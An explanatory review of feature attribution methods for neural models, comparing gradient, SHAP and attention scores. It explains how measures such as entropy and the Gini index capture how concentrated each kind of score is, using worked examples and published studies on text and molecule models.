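# Why gradient and SHAP scores can concentrate on a few inputs while attention spreads, and how to read the resulting explanations

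## What gradient, Shapley and attention scores each measure

Feature attribution, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, gives each input to a trained model a score for its part in one prediction. The inputs may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table, or the tokens (words and pieces of words) of a sentence. Most people read the list of scores, called an attribution, as a ranking in which the largest score marks the input that mattered most. Three kinds of score are common. Gradient saliency comes from the derivative of the model's output. Shapley values come from game theory, and a family of methods and software called SHAP estimates them. Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, computes as part of making its prediction.

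On the same prediction, gradient and SHAP scores often put most of their total on one or two inputs, while attention weights spread over many. This is a tendency, and it has clear exceptions. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), for example, compared attribution maps from two translation models by their entropy, a measure of spread, and found attention among the three least spread-out methods. (In one of the two models the reason was rather dull: the last input token took the most weight for every output word.)

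Part of the difference in shape has a simple source, which is that the three scores are measurements of different quantities.

### Gradients

Take a model whose output is one number $f(x)$, such as its score for the class "positive review". The gradient for an input is the rate at which $f$ changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied gradients to deep image classifiers to rank pixels by their influence on the class score. It starts from a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of the coefficient $w_i$ is a natural measure of how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, with the partial derivatives at that image as coefficients. A single backward pass computes all of them.

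A colour pixel consists of three numbers, so it has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. Text has the same problem on a larger scale. A token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and as *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, gradient methods produce a score for each of those numbers when most users want one score per word. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ for the gradient vector that belongs to it. The usual choices are:

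- the norm (length) of the gradient, either $\|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$ or $\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_k |g_{ik}|$;
- the mean of the components of $g_i$;
- gradient times input, the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$.

The way a word's gradient is reduced to a single score can change the word's rank. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the gradient is $(3, -3)$. The L2 norm is about 4.2, the L1 norm is 6, and the mean is 0. Gradient times input is 0 if the embedding is $(1, 1)$ and 6 if it is $(1, -1)$. Two analysts could therefore both report "the gradient" for this word, with one ranking it at the top of the list and the other at the bottom.

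In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) say that the gradient norm measures *sensitivity*, or how much the output would change if the input changed. Gradient times input measures what they call *saliency* in a narrower sense, the marginal effect of the word that is actually there. A model can be very sensitive at a position where the current word contributes little. The norm also has no sign, so a word that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it.

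In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied gradient saliency to sentiment classifiers and found an early example of concentrated attribution. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks gave high saliency to "hate", and one gave almost none to any other word. But the method failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simplest network correctly classified this sentence as very negative, yet had high gradients only in the second clause. Given that clause alone, the same network confidently predicted a positive label, so the negative prediction depended on the first clause, which the gradients missed.

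### Credit relative to a baseline

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, so it can be zero even when that input was decisive. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$ and $x$ is the only variable that could account for the difference.

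To say that $x$ deserves credit here is to compare $x = 2$ with $x = 0$. That second point is the baseline, the reference input that stands in for "nothing there". For images it is often a black picture; for text it may be a row of zero vectors or of mask tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient on the way:

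$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In practice, an average over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding dimensions. The scores over all inputs sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, which a plain gradient lacks.

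Shapley values also divide up a difference from a baseline, but they switch inputs on and off instead of sliding them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee is worth, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and average the differences. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ inputs, there are $n!$ orders in which to switch them on one at a time. If $B_r$ is the set of inputs that come on before input $i$ in the order $r$, the Shapley value of $i$ is

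$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{r}\Big(v\big(B_r \cup \{i\}\big) - v(B_r)\Big)$$

The term in brackets is how much the output changes when $i$ comes on, and the formula averages this change over all the orders. Each group $S$ therefore counts in proportion to the number of orders in which exactly its members come before $i$.

Most models cannot run with a missing column, so to compute $v(S)$ the analyst must decide what replaces the absent inputs. The analyst can fill them in from a single baseline, draw values from the whole dataset and average the outputs (the *marginal* version), or do the same using only cases that match the inputs still present (the *conditional* version). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP through the conditional version, $v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, and then assumed that the inputs are independent to make it computable.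 As Chen and colleagues note, the choice of baseline can change the scores greatly.

For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to $\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$, while the gradient is $w_i$. If an input has a coefficient of 10, its gradient is 10, which may be the largest of any input. But if its value in a given case is exactly average, its Shapley value is 0, because it does not move the prediction away from the average prediction.

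Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values instead switch the inputs on one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both are on, so the input switched on second gets the whole gain, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, which seems right. Two methods that assign credit relative to the same baseline can therefore differ in how concentrated their scores are.

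Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ inputs, which is 64 subsets for six inputs and over a billion for thirty. SHAP software therefore samples subsets or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model. GradientExplainer, a shortcut for neural networks, averages gradients between the input and baselines drawn from data, so scores labeled SHAP may come from gradients.

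### Attention weights

Attention is a step inside the model. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer on, three learned matrices turn each token's current vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query $q_i$ of position $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token by a dot product, scales the results, and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

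$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over the tokens. The output for position $i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

An attention head outputs an average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by attention, so each token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this product. A token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

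This invented numerical example uses a simplified form of the classifier that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyse in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. The simplified version has one layer, one attention step and a linear readout. The input is the review "the film was long but superb", and an output above zero means "positive". Because the readout is linear, each token's value vector reduces to a single number, its value score, which is what the token would add to the output if it had all the attention.

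| Token | Attention weight | Value score | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| was | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| long | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |
| but | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

The attention weights are nearly even. The largest is only a third bigger than the smallest, "film" ties with "superb", and "the" gets as much as "long". The products are concentrated on "superb", which contributes 0.80 to the output of 0.75 and accounts for 76% of the total absolute value, against 14% for "long" and 10% for "film". Three of the six words contribute nothing. "Long" lowers the output, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative.

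These products hold the attention weights fixed, but deleting a word would also raise the weights of the remaining words. The value scores may also be more uneven than those in a typical attention step. In BERT, a much-studied language model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of the transformed value vectors mostly stays within about 22% of its average. But vectors of equal length can still have different value scores, because one can raise a given output while another lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

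### Many heads, many layers

Real transformers run several attention steps, called heads, in parallel in each of several layers. The encoder in Vaswani and colleagues' original model had six layers of eight heads. For a six-token sentence, that gives 48 tables of 36 weights, or 1,728 weights in total, which an attribution has to reduce to six scores, one per token. One common method keeps only the row of a special classification token, whose vector feeds the final prediction, and takes the average or the maximum over heads. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the average and the maximum can give very different explanations. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) instead averages the weight that each element receives from all the others.

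Attention weights are harder to interpret in deeper models. Bastings and Filippova point out that an attention weight describes one point in the computation, and that the vectors it applies to may already contain information from other inputs. If the example above had another layer underneath, in which the position of "but" took 40% of its content from "superb", part of the 0.15 weight on "but" would be weight on "superb" (0.06, if content mixes in simple proportion), even though the column would still be labelled "but".

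Attention rollout tries to trace the mixing back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer $\ell$ into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$. They then blend that matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, because every layer also carries each token's old vector forward through a so-called residual connection, and multiply through the $L$ layers:

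$$R = \tfrac12\big(I + A^{(L)}\big)\cdots\tfrac12\big(I + A^{(1)}\big)$$

Each row of $R$ sums to one, and the row for the classification token gives one weight per original token. Rollout was tested on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Raw attention in that model was almost uniform above the third layer. Tokens were ranked by how much blanking out each one changed the prediction. The last layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with that ranking, and rollout had 0.71. This is a big improvement, but on a small model with a narrow task. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout.

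Rollout omits the value and output projections, the normalisation steps, and the feed-forward sublayers that transform each token's vector between attention steps, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. In the six-word example, rollout follows the second column of the table through the layers and ignores the third. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat it as a description of how attention passes information between inputs, not as a faithful attribution of the whole model. In their own networks, which predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, rollout and approximate SHAP scores agreed on some of the top variables but only weakly across the full ranking.

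### Three different questions

The definitions sort the scores by what they could tell a reader at best.

| Score | Question | Sign | Scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How much would the output move if this input changed a tiny bit? | never negative | nothing fixed |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley value | How much of the distance from the baseline output is due to this input? | either | output minus baseline output |
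| Attention weight | What proportion of this token's value vector goes into the average at this one internal step? | never negative | 1 |

Gradient times input falls between the first two rows. It uses only the local gradient but multiplies it by the input's value, which implicitly compares the input with zero. Rollout extends the last row over several steps.

Researchers often put gradient, Shapley and attention scores on one chart. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies neural networks to a problem in mathematics, uses gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SHAP and attention rollout, and converts the scores into normalised profiles that share a scale. This is a sensible way to compare the shapes of the profiles, but it removes the units, which are the most visible sign that the methods measure different things.

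Disagreement between the scores need not mean that one of them is faulty. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, every method they tried rated "questionable" as highly significant, but attention ranked "popular" first, whether averaged over heads or taken at its maximum. The disagreement is starker in *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), which predicts pedestrian flow from the buildings around a place. Its attention weights are highest for the zone within 100 metres, but by SHAP values, features from that zone contribute little to the prediction. The study concludes that SHAP is the more reliable guide to contributions, which is reasonable because SHAP at least measures changes in the output. But Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution is free of assumptions. The SHAP result for the nearest zone depends on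 which data stood in for the buildings when the software treated them as absent.

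## Measuring how concentrated a set of scores is

To compare the concentration of scores that come in different units, first divide the absolute value of each score $a_i$ by the sum of all the absolute values:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

The result is the input's share. Shares are never negative and add up to one. In the review "the film was long but superb", the attention weights are already shares, while the products of weight and value give "superb" a share of 76%, "long" 14% and "film" 10%.

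### Entropy and the effective number of inputs

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the *complexity* of an explanation as the entropy of its shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

An input with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one input has the whole total and $\ln n$ when all $n$ inputs have equal shares. In the review, the attention weights have an entropy of 1.78, just below the maximum of $\ln 6 = 1.79$, and the absolute products have an entropy of 0.71.

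The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. It is the effective number of inputs, or the number of equally important inputs that would have the same entropy. This number is 5.9 for the attention weights and 2.0 for the products, whose entropy is 0.71. Three words have non-zero products, but these products are only about as spread out as two equal ones would be.

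### The Gini index and simple counts

Economists devised the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Sort the shares from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest, and compute

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{(k)}\,\frac{n - k + \tfrac12}{n}$$

The index is 0 when all inputs have the same score. When one input has the entire score, the index is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is 0.83 for six words and practically 1 for an image with thousands of pixels.

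Two simpler measures are the top-$k$ share, which is the fraction of the total held by the $k$ inputs with the largest scores, and the 80% count, which is the smallest number of inputs that together hold 80% of the total. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) reports the 80% count alongside the Gini index.

| Measure | Attention weights | Absolute weight × value | Possible range for six inputs |
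|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.78 | 0.71 | 0 to 1.79 |
| Effective number | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1 to 6 |
| Gini index | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0 to 0.83 |
| Top-1 share | 20% | 76% | 17% to 100% |
| Top-2 share | 40% | 90% | 33% to 100% |
| 80% count | 5 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

All the measures agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose one of 1,001 inputs has half the total and the other thousand split the rest evenly. The top-1 share is 50% and the Gini index is 0.50, which suggests moderate concentration, but the effective number is 63 and it takes 601 inputs to reach 80%. A long tail of tiny scores strongly affects entropy and the 80% count, while the top-1 share doesn't depend on how the tail is arranged. Similarly, the top-2 share doesn't depend on how the top two inputs divide their total, so it would still be 90% in the review if "superb" and "long" had 45% each. The 80% count can also jump after a small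 change in the scores. If the share of "superb" rose from 76% to 80%, the count would drop from 2 to 1.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. One requirement is that moving some score from a larger input to a smaller one must lower the measured concentration. Another is that multiplying every score by the same positive number must change nothing. (The main entropy measure in their comparison uses squared scores and did badly, but that result does not carry over to Bhatt and colleagues' version, which passes both of these tests.)

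The Gini index meets two of Hurley and Rickard's other requirements, and the effective number fails both. The first is that a measure should not change when the whole list is repeated. If the review appears twice in a row and every word keeps its score, the Gini index of the products stays at 0.72, while the effective number doubles from 2.0 to 4.1. The second is that adding zeros should make the scores count as more concentrated. If six words with zero scores are added instead, the Gini index rises to 0.86, while the effective number stays at 2.0. Hurley and Rickard grant that the first requirement is arguable. It seems very arguable for explanations, since a person who has to read four words instead of two would probably say that the list got longer.

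### Inputs of different length

The maximum raw entropy depends on the number of inputs. Bhatt and colleagues' complexity runs from 0 to the natural log of the number of features, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). An entropy of 3 is therefore impossible for a six-word sentence, while for a 512-token document it means an effective number of about 20, which is quite concentrated. As a result, an average of raw entropies over texts of mixed length partly measures text length.

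A common remedy is normalised entropy, $H / \ln n$, which lies between 0 and 1. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for models that combine data types such as text and images, describes its use on attention heads. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for models that read documents, uses it because the benchmark's inputs vary in size. For the review, normalised entropy is 0.99 for attention and 0.40 for the products.

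Normalising gives a fixed range, but it doesn't make short and long inputs fully comparable. The table shows lists in which some inputs have equal scores and the rest score zero.

| Inputs with equal scores | Effective number | Normalised entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 of 512 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.996 |
| 3 of 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 256 of 512 | 256 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

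When the total number of inputs changes, the effective number stays the same if the same *number* of them matters, and the Gini index stays the same if the same *fraction* matters. Normalised entropy changes in both cases. An analyst who wants to know how many words a reader must look at should report the effective number and the length of the input.

### Choices made before measuring

The measurements also depend on how the analyst processes the scores beforehand. These processing choices get less attention than the choice of measure, but several of them affect the result more.

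The measured concentration also depends on how negative scores are handled. Taking absolute values counts "long" as an important word even though it lowers the output. Keeping only the positive scores removes it, and the effective number for the products falls from 2.0 to 1.4. Dividing each signed score by the signed total of 0.75 would give "superb" 107%, which can't be a share because it exceeds 100%. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a study of units extracted from a language model's internal activity, computes its top-$k$ share from the positive scores alone.

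The same study computes entropy after passing the scores through a softmax, which makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. This method gives the signed products in the review an effective number of 5.6, which makes them look nearly as evenly spread as attention. If every product were ten times larger, the effective number would be 1.0.

Squaring the scores exaggerates the differences between them, which widens the gap between a concentrated list and an even one. The effective number of the products drops from 2.0 to 1.3, but that of the nearly even attention weights drops only from 5.9 to 5.8.

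*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures entropy over only the top few items of each explanation. That makes sense if nobody reads the rest, but it leaves out how much of the total score the rest holds. With only the top two words, attention has an effective number of 2.0 and the products have 1.5, so most of the contrast between them disappears.

Software often adds padding tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. These tokens normally get zero attention. Leaving six of them in the list raises the Gini index of the attention weights from 0.07 to 0.53, although the weights on the words are as even as before. The effective number doesn't change.

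Tables and images have the same problem. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) use a dataset of mushrooms with 22 categorical attributes, encoded as 120 columns, one for each possible value. Each mushroom has one active column per attribute, and integrated gradients give the inactive columns a score of zero. So even if all 22 attributes had equal scores, the Gini index would be 0.82. Black pixels around a handwritten digit have a similar effect. Chalasani and colleagues therefore compare the change in the Gini index between two models on the same data, which is good practice.

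**Special tokens.** Many language models add a separator token to the text. Suppose it took 80% of the attention and the six words split the rest in their old proportions. The effective number would be 2.4 counting the separator and 5.9 leaving it out. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how the attention head distributes its weight over all the tokens, and the second over the words alone.

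**Word pieces.** A model may split "superb" into two pieces, each with a product of 0.40. Counting the pieces separately gives an effective number of 3.4, and adding their products together first brings it back to 2.0. Saifullah and colleagues add the scores within a word and then scale the sum down by the number of pieces, which gives 2.5 and keeps long words from gaining importance from their length alone. They point out that methods which remove whole words at a time produce coarser, simpler-looking explanations than gradient methods, which score every number in an embedding. A comparison between methods is fair only if their final scores are for the same units.

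**Colour scales.** Heat maps usually divide every score by the largest one. This leaves the shares and all the measures above unchanged, but it can make a small score look large. "Film" and "superb" get full colour in the attention map, but so would a token with 0.3% of the attention in a long document if no other token had more. Some plotting code also subtracts the smallest score first, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. That turns the six attention weights into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The effective number computed from these plotted values is 2.0, the same as for the products.

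A count of scores above a fixed threshold is even more fragile. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) uses such a count alongside the Gini index to compare explanations for sentences about men and women. With a threshold of 0.1, two of the absolute products in the review exceed it. Dividing every score by the largest puts "film" above the threshold as well. Perfectly even attention over twenty tokens gives each token 0.05, so the count is zero and the flattest possible list ranks as the sparsest.

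### Confidence, agreement and faithfulness

Concentration is separate from the model's confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. If every product in the review were ten times larger, the output would rise from 0.75 to 7.5. With the usual conversion to a probability, the predicted chance that the review is positive would rise from 68% to over 99.9%, but the shares and every measure computed from them would stay the same. Scores can also be concentrated when the prediction is uncertain. If only two words contribute, one +5 and the other −5, the effective number is 2, but the contributions cancel and the predicted chance is 50%.

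Concentration also doesn't show whether two methods agree. All of these measures ignore which input has which score, so two methods can each put everything on a single input and pick different ones. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of the score lists $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has the minimum complexity of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the maximum for two inputs. Similarly, if two attention heads each put all their weight on a different token, their average is split equally between the two tokens. Averaging the weights before measuring entropy can therefore give a higher value than measuring each head's entropy and averaging the results.

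The most serious mistake is to confuse concentration with faithfulness, which is how well the scores match what the output depends on. Bhatt and colleagues define faithfulness separately from complexity. They set groups of inputs to a baseline and compute the correlation between each group's summed scores and the resulting change in the output. An explanation with equal scores can do well on this test. If a model adds six inputs that all have the same value, for example, equal scores are correct. A rule that always assigns the entire score to the first word would have a complexity of 0 without using the model at all.

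In Delbianco and Tohmé's results, some attributions had identical rankings and identical deletion scores but different Gini values. This is expected because deletion scores of this kind measure how the output changes as the top-ranked inputs are removed, which depends only on the order of the scores. For example, squaring the products in the review keeps their order but raises the Gini index from 0.72 to 0.81.

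### Why prefer a short explanation at all?

The main argument for sparse explanations is that they are easier for people to understand. Bhatt and colleagues argue that humans cannot process much information at once, so an explanation that involves every input may be useless even if it is faithful. Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want a simple reason and weakly relevant features make it harder to see.

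A measure of simplicity gives a simple explanation a good score even when it is wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tests explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers, reports that a sparseness score based on the Gini index favoured a compact but misleading attribution map for an image labelled "forest". A forest can fill most of a picture, so a spread-out map may well be the accurate one. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of criteria for judging explanations, reports that Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produces maps that look cleaner than plain gradient maps but are less faithful to the model.

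How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list on which every item would change the decision, with a scientist studying protein interactions. The scientist can weed out a few irrelevant items, so a missing one is a bigger problem.

They also describe *effective complexity*, which ties length to the model's behaviour. It is the smallest number of top-ranked inputs that must stay in place to keep the expected error within a chosen tolerance. In the review, with the attention weights held fixed, keeping the contribution of "superb" and setting the other five to zero moves the output from 0.75 to 0.80. With a tolerance of 0.1, the effective complexity is therefore 1, although the entropy of the products corresponds to two words. With a tolerance of 0.01, "superb" alone would not be enough.

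## How concentrated the scores are in published comparisons

Many studies compute gradient, SHAP and attention scores, but few measure how concentrated each set of scores is on the same model. Recent support for the pattern that gradient and SHAP scores concentrate on a few inputs while attention spreads comes mainly from researchers' descriptions of charts and heat maps. Studies that compute entropy or a similar measure have more mixed results, and some contradict the pattern.

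### Language models

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients, SHAP and attention rollout on one DistilBERT model, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients gave high scores to words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout often favoured punctuation, common function words and the classification token. SHAP picked out words that matter for sentiment, but its scores looked noisy and changed from run to run.

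This only partly fits the pattern. Kancharla judged the explanations by eye and computed no measure of spread. The noisy SHAP scores are probably not very concentrated, while the rollout weights may be quite concentrated if the classification token takes a large share of them. The rollout weights would then have low entropy even though every word of the review gets little weight.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes rollout as prone to "noisy or diffuse" maps that highlight too many tokens. Its theoretical argument is that softmax attention tends to even out as the number of tokens grows. Its experiment, on the language model Llama 3.1-8B, tested how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer within a passage, and rollout did only slightly better than random scores. Both flat scores and scores that peak sharply on the wrong token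 would do badly on this test, so the result doesn't establish that rollout's scores were flat.

The low entropy of attention in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* remains a counterexample to the pattern. Dhaini and colleagues computed the Gini index for six methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, on four BERT-type models and GPT-2. They left out attention, so their results don't show whether it is more or less concentrated than the other scores. They did find that concentration depends on the sentence as well as the method. Some of their data consists of sentence pairs that differ only in words like "she" and "he", and all six methods could produce significantly different Gini values for male and female sentences. The gap between two methods may therefore be smaller or larger on a different set of sentences.

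### Does sparse attention make gradients sparse?

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether forcing attention onto a few positions also reduces the number of words that influence the model. They trained BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read text in both directions) and transformers with two layers and one attention head. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews from two datasets (IMDb and SST) and the topic of newsgroup posts. In some models, they replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero.

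Attention in these models applies to hidden states, the vectors the network computes for each position after reading the text. Meister and colleagues measured how much each input word influences each hidden state. They took the gradient of the hidden state's norm with respect to each word's embedding, turned the gradient norms into shares, and computed the normalised entropy of those shares.

| Model and attention function | IMDb | Newsgroups | SST |
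|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 100-token text, the lowest value in the table would correspond to an effective number of 8 inputs and the highest to 72. So even if sparse attention selected a single hidden state, that state would still depend on many words.

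Meister and colleagues also measured each word's influence on the final prediction, both by the gradient norm and by deleting one word at a time. The entropy of these influence scores was high in all models and settings. This is good evidence against assuming that gradient scores are concentrated, because the study used the plain gradient norm and measured spread directly. It doesn't show that attention was sharper, since the study reports no entropies for the attention weights.

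Their further claim, that sparser attention makes gradient importance *more* spread out, is harder to accept. The evidence is a set of correlations between the entropy of gradient importance and $\lambda$, a parameter whose larger values make attention sparser. The correlations are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Taken at face value, this means that entropy *fell* as attention became sparser, which is the opposite of the claim. A footnote identifies the measure as Kendall's $\tau$-b, a rank correlation, which doesn't reverse the sign. Perhaps they computed the correlations on a reversed scale, such as $-\lambda$, which would support the claim, but they don't mention one.

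A rank correlation also measures only how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. If entropy fell only from 0.95 to 0.94 as $\lambda$ rose, the correlation could still be close to −1. The high level of entropy is therefore a safer finding than the direction of the change.

Making attention sparser didn't reliably bring it closer to the gradient scores either. Switching from softmax to sparsemax lowered the average rank correlation between attention and gradient norms from 0.67 to 0.44 for the transformer on IMDb, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.45 for the BiLSTM on SST.

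### Molecules

Chemists often apply transformers to SMILES strings, which represent molecules as lines of text (ethanol is CCO). In *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on these strings to predict the result of the Ames test, which checks whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. They applied eight explanation methods and computed the entropy of each list of scores.

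Integrated gradients, SHAP, raw attention and attention rollout all had similarly high entropy, contrary to the pattern of gradient and SHAP scores being more concentrated than attention. AttGrads and CAT, which combine gradients with the model's internal attention steps, were in the same range. Only Grads and AttCAT had significantly lower entropy.

"Grads" is the gradient of the output with respect to the *attention weights* in the last layer, averaged over heads. It measures how the prediction would change if a token received slightly more attention, whereas gradient saliency measures the effect of changing the token's embedding. The study doesn't include the plain input gradient, so it provides more evidence about SHAP and attention than about gradient saliency.

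The other three names cover different products:

- AttGrads multiplies the gradients of the attention weights by the weights themselves and sums over layers.
- CAT multiplies the outputs of the attention layers by their gradients.
- AttCAT multiplies the CAT scores by attention as well.

Entropy was higher with attention weights in one case (AttGrads compared with Grads) and lower in the other (AttCAT compared with CAT). Hartog and colleagues implemented all four of these methods themselves and warn that the results for them could depend on the implementation. They used a standard software library for integrated gradients and SHAP.

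Hartog and colleagues found that entropy was nearly the same for a pre-trained model and a completely random one. The pre-trained model scored 0.798 on AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing gets about 0.5, and the random model scored 0.474. High entropy therefore doesn't show that the trained model had learned to use many parts of the molecule. They suspect that the explanations mostly reflect how the software splits the string into tokens.

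Some of the flatness may also come from averaging. To get one number per token, the study averaged scores over embedding dimensions or, for attention, over positions. If different positions attend to different tokens, their average is flatter than the individual rows. This can't explain why SHAP was equally flat, though. Low entropy also didn't mean that the scores matched expert knowledge better, since Grads and AttCAT gave the smallest shares to the fragments that experts associate with mutations.

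Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, argue that inconsistent explanations come mainly from inaccurate models. Their own model, a transformer followed by a convolutional network, reached 0.85 on the Ames task. They compared five methods:

- integrated gradients;
- GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients;
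- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network;
- occlusion, which masks one token at a time;
- Grad-CAM, which weights the internal maps of a convolutional network by their gradients.

In a molecule with an epoxide, a reactive ring of one oxygen and two carbon atoms, the first three methods put almost all their scores on the ring. Grad-CAM's scores spread into the neighbouring atoms. This supports the claim that gradient and SHAP scores are concentrated, but the agreement between GradientSHAP and integrated gradients isn't independent evidence. Both methods average gradients along paths from a baseline, and Khasanova and Tetko used a zero baseline for both, so their results should be nearly identical.

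Khasanova and Tetko then flipped some of the training labels to make the model worse. At a model score of 0.66, the explanations of the same molecule highlighted more tokens, which suggests that an inaccurate model gives flatter token scores. Hartog and colleagues' entropies don't fit this, since they barely changed between a fairly good model and a random one. Khasanova and Tetko place those earlier models between 0.64 and 0.72, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.798 that Hartog and colleagues report. Hartog and colleagues have better evidence on spread because they measured entropy, while Khasanova and Tetko judged sharpness from heat maps of individual molecules and rescaled the colours separately for each map. Khasanova and Tetko also didn't test attention weights.

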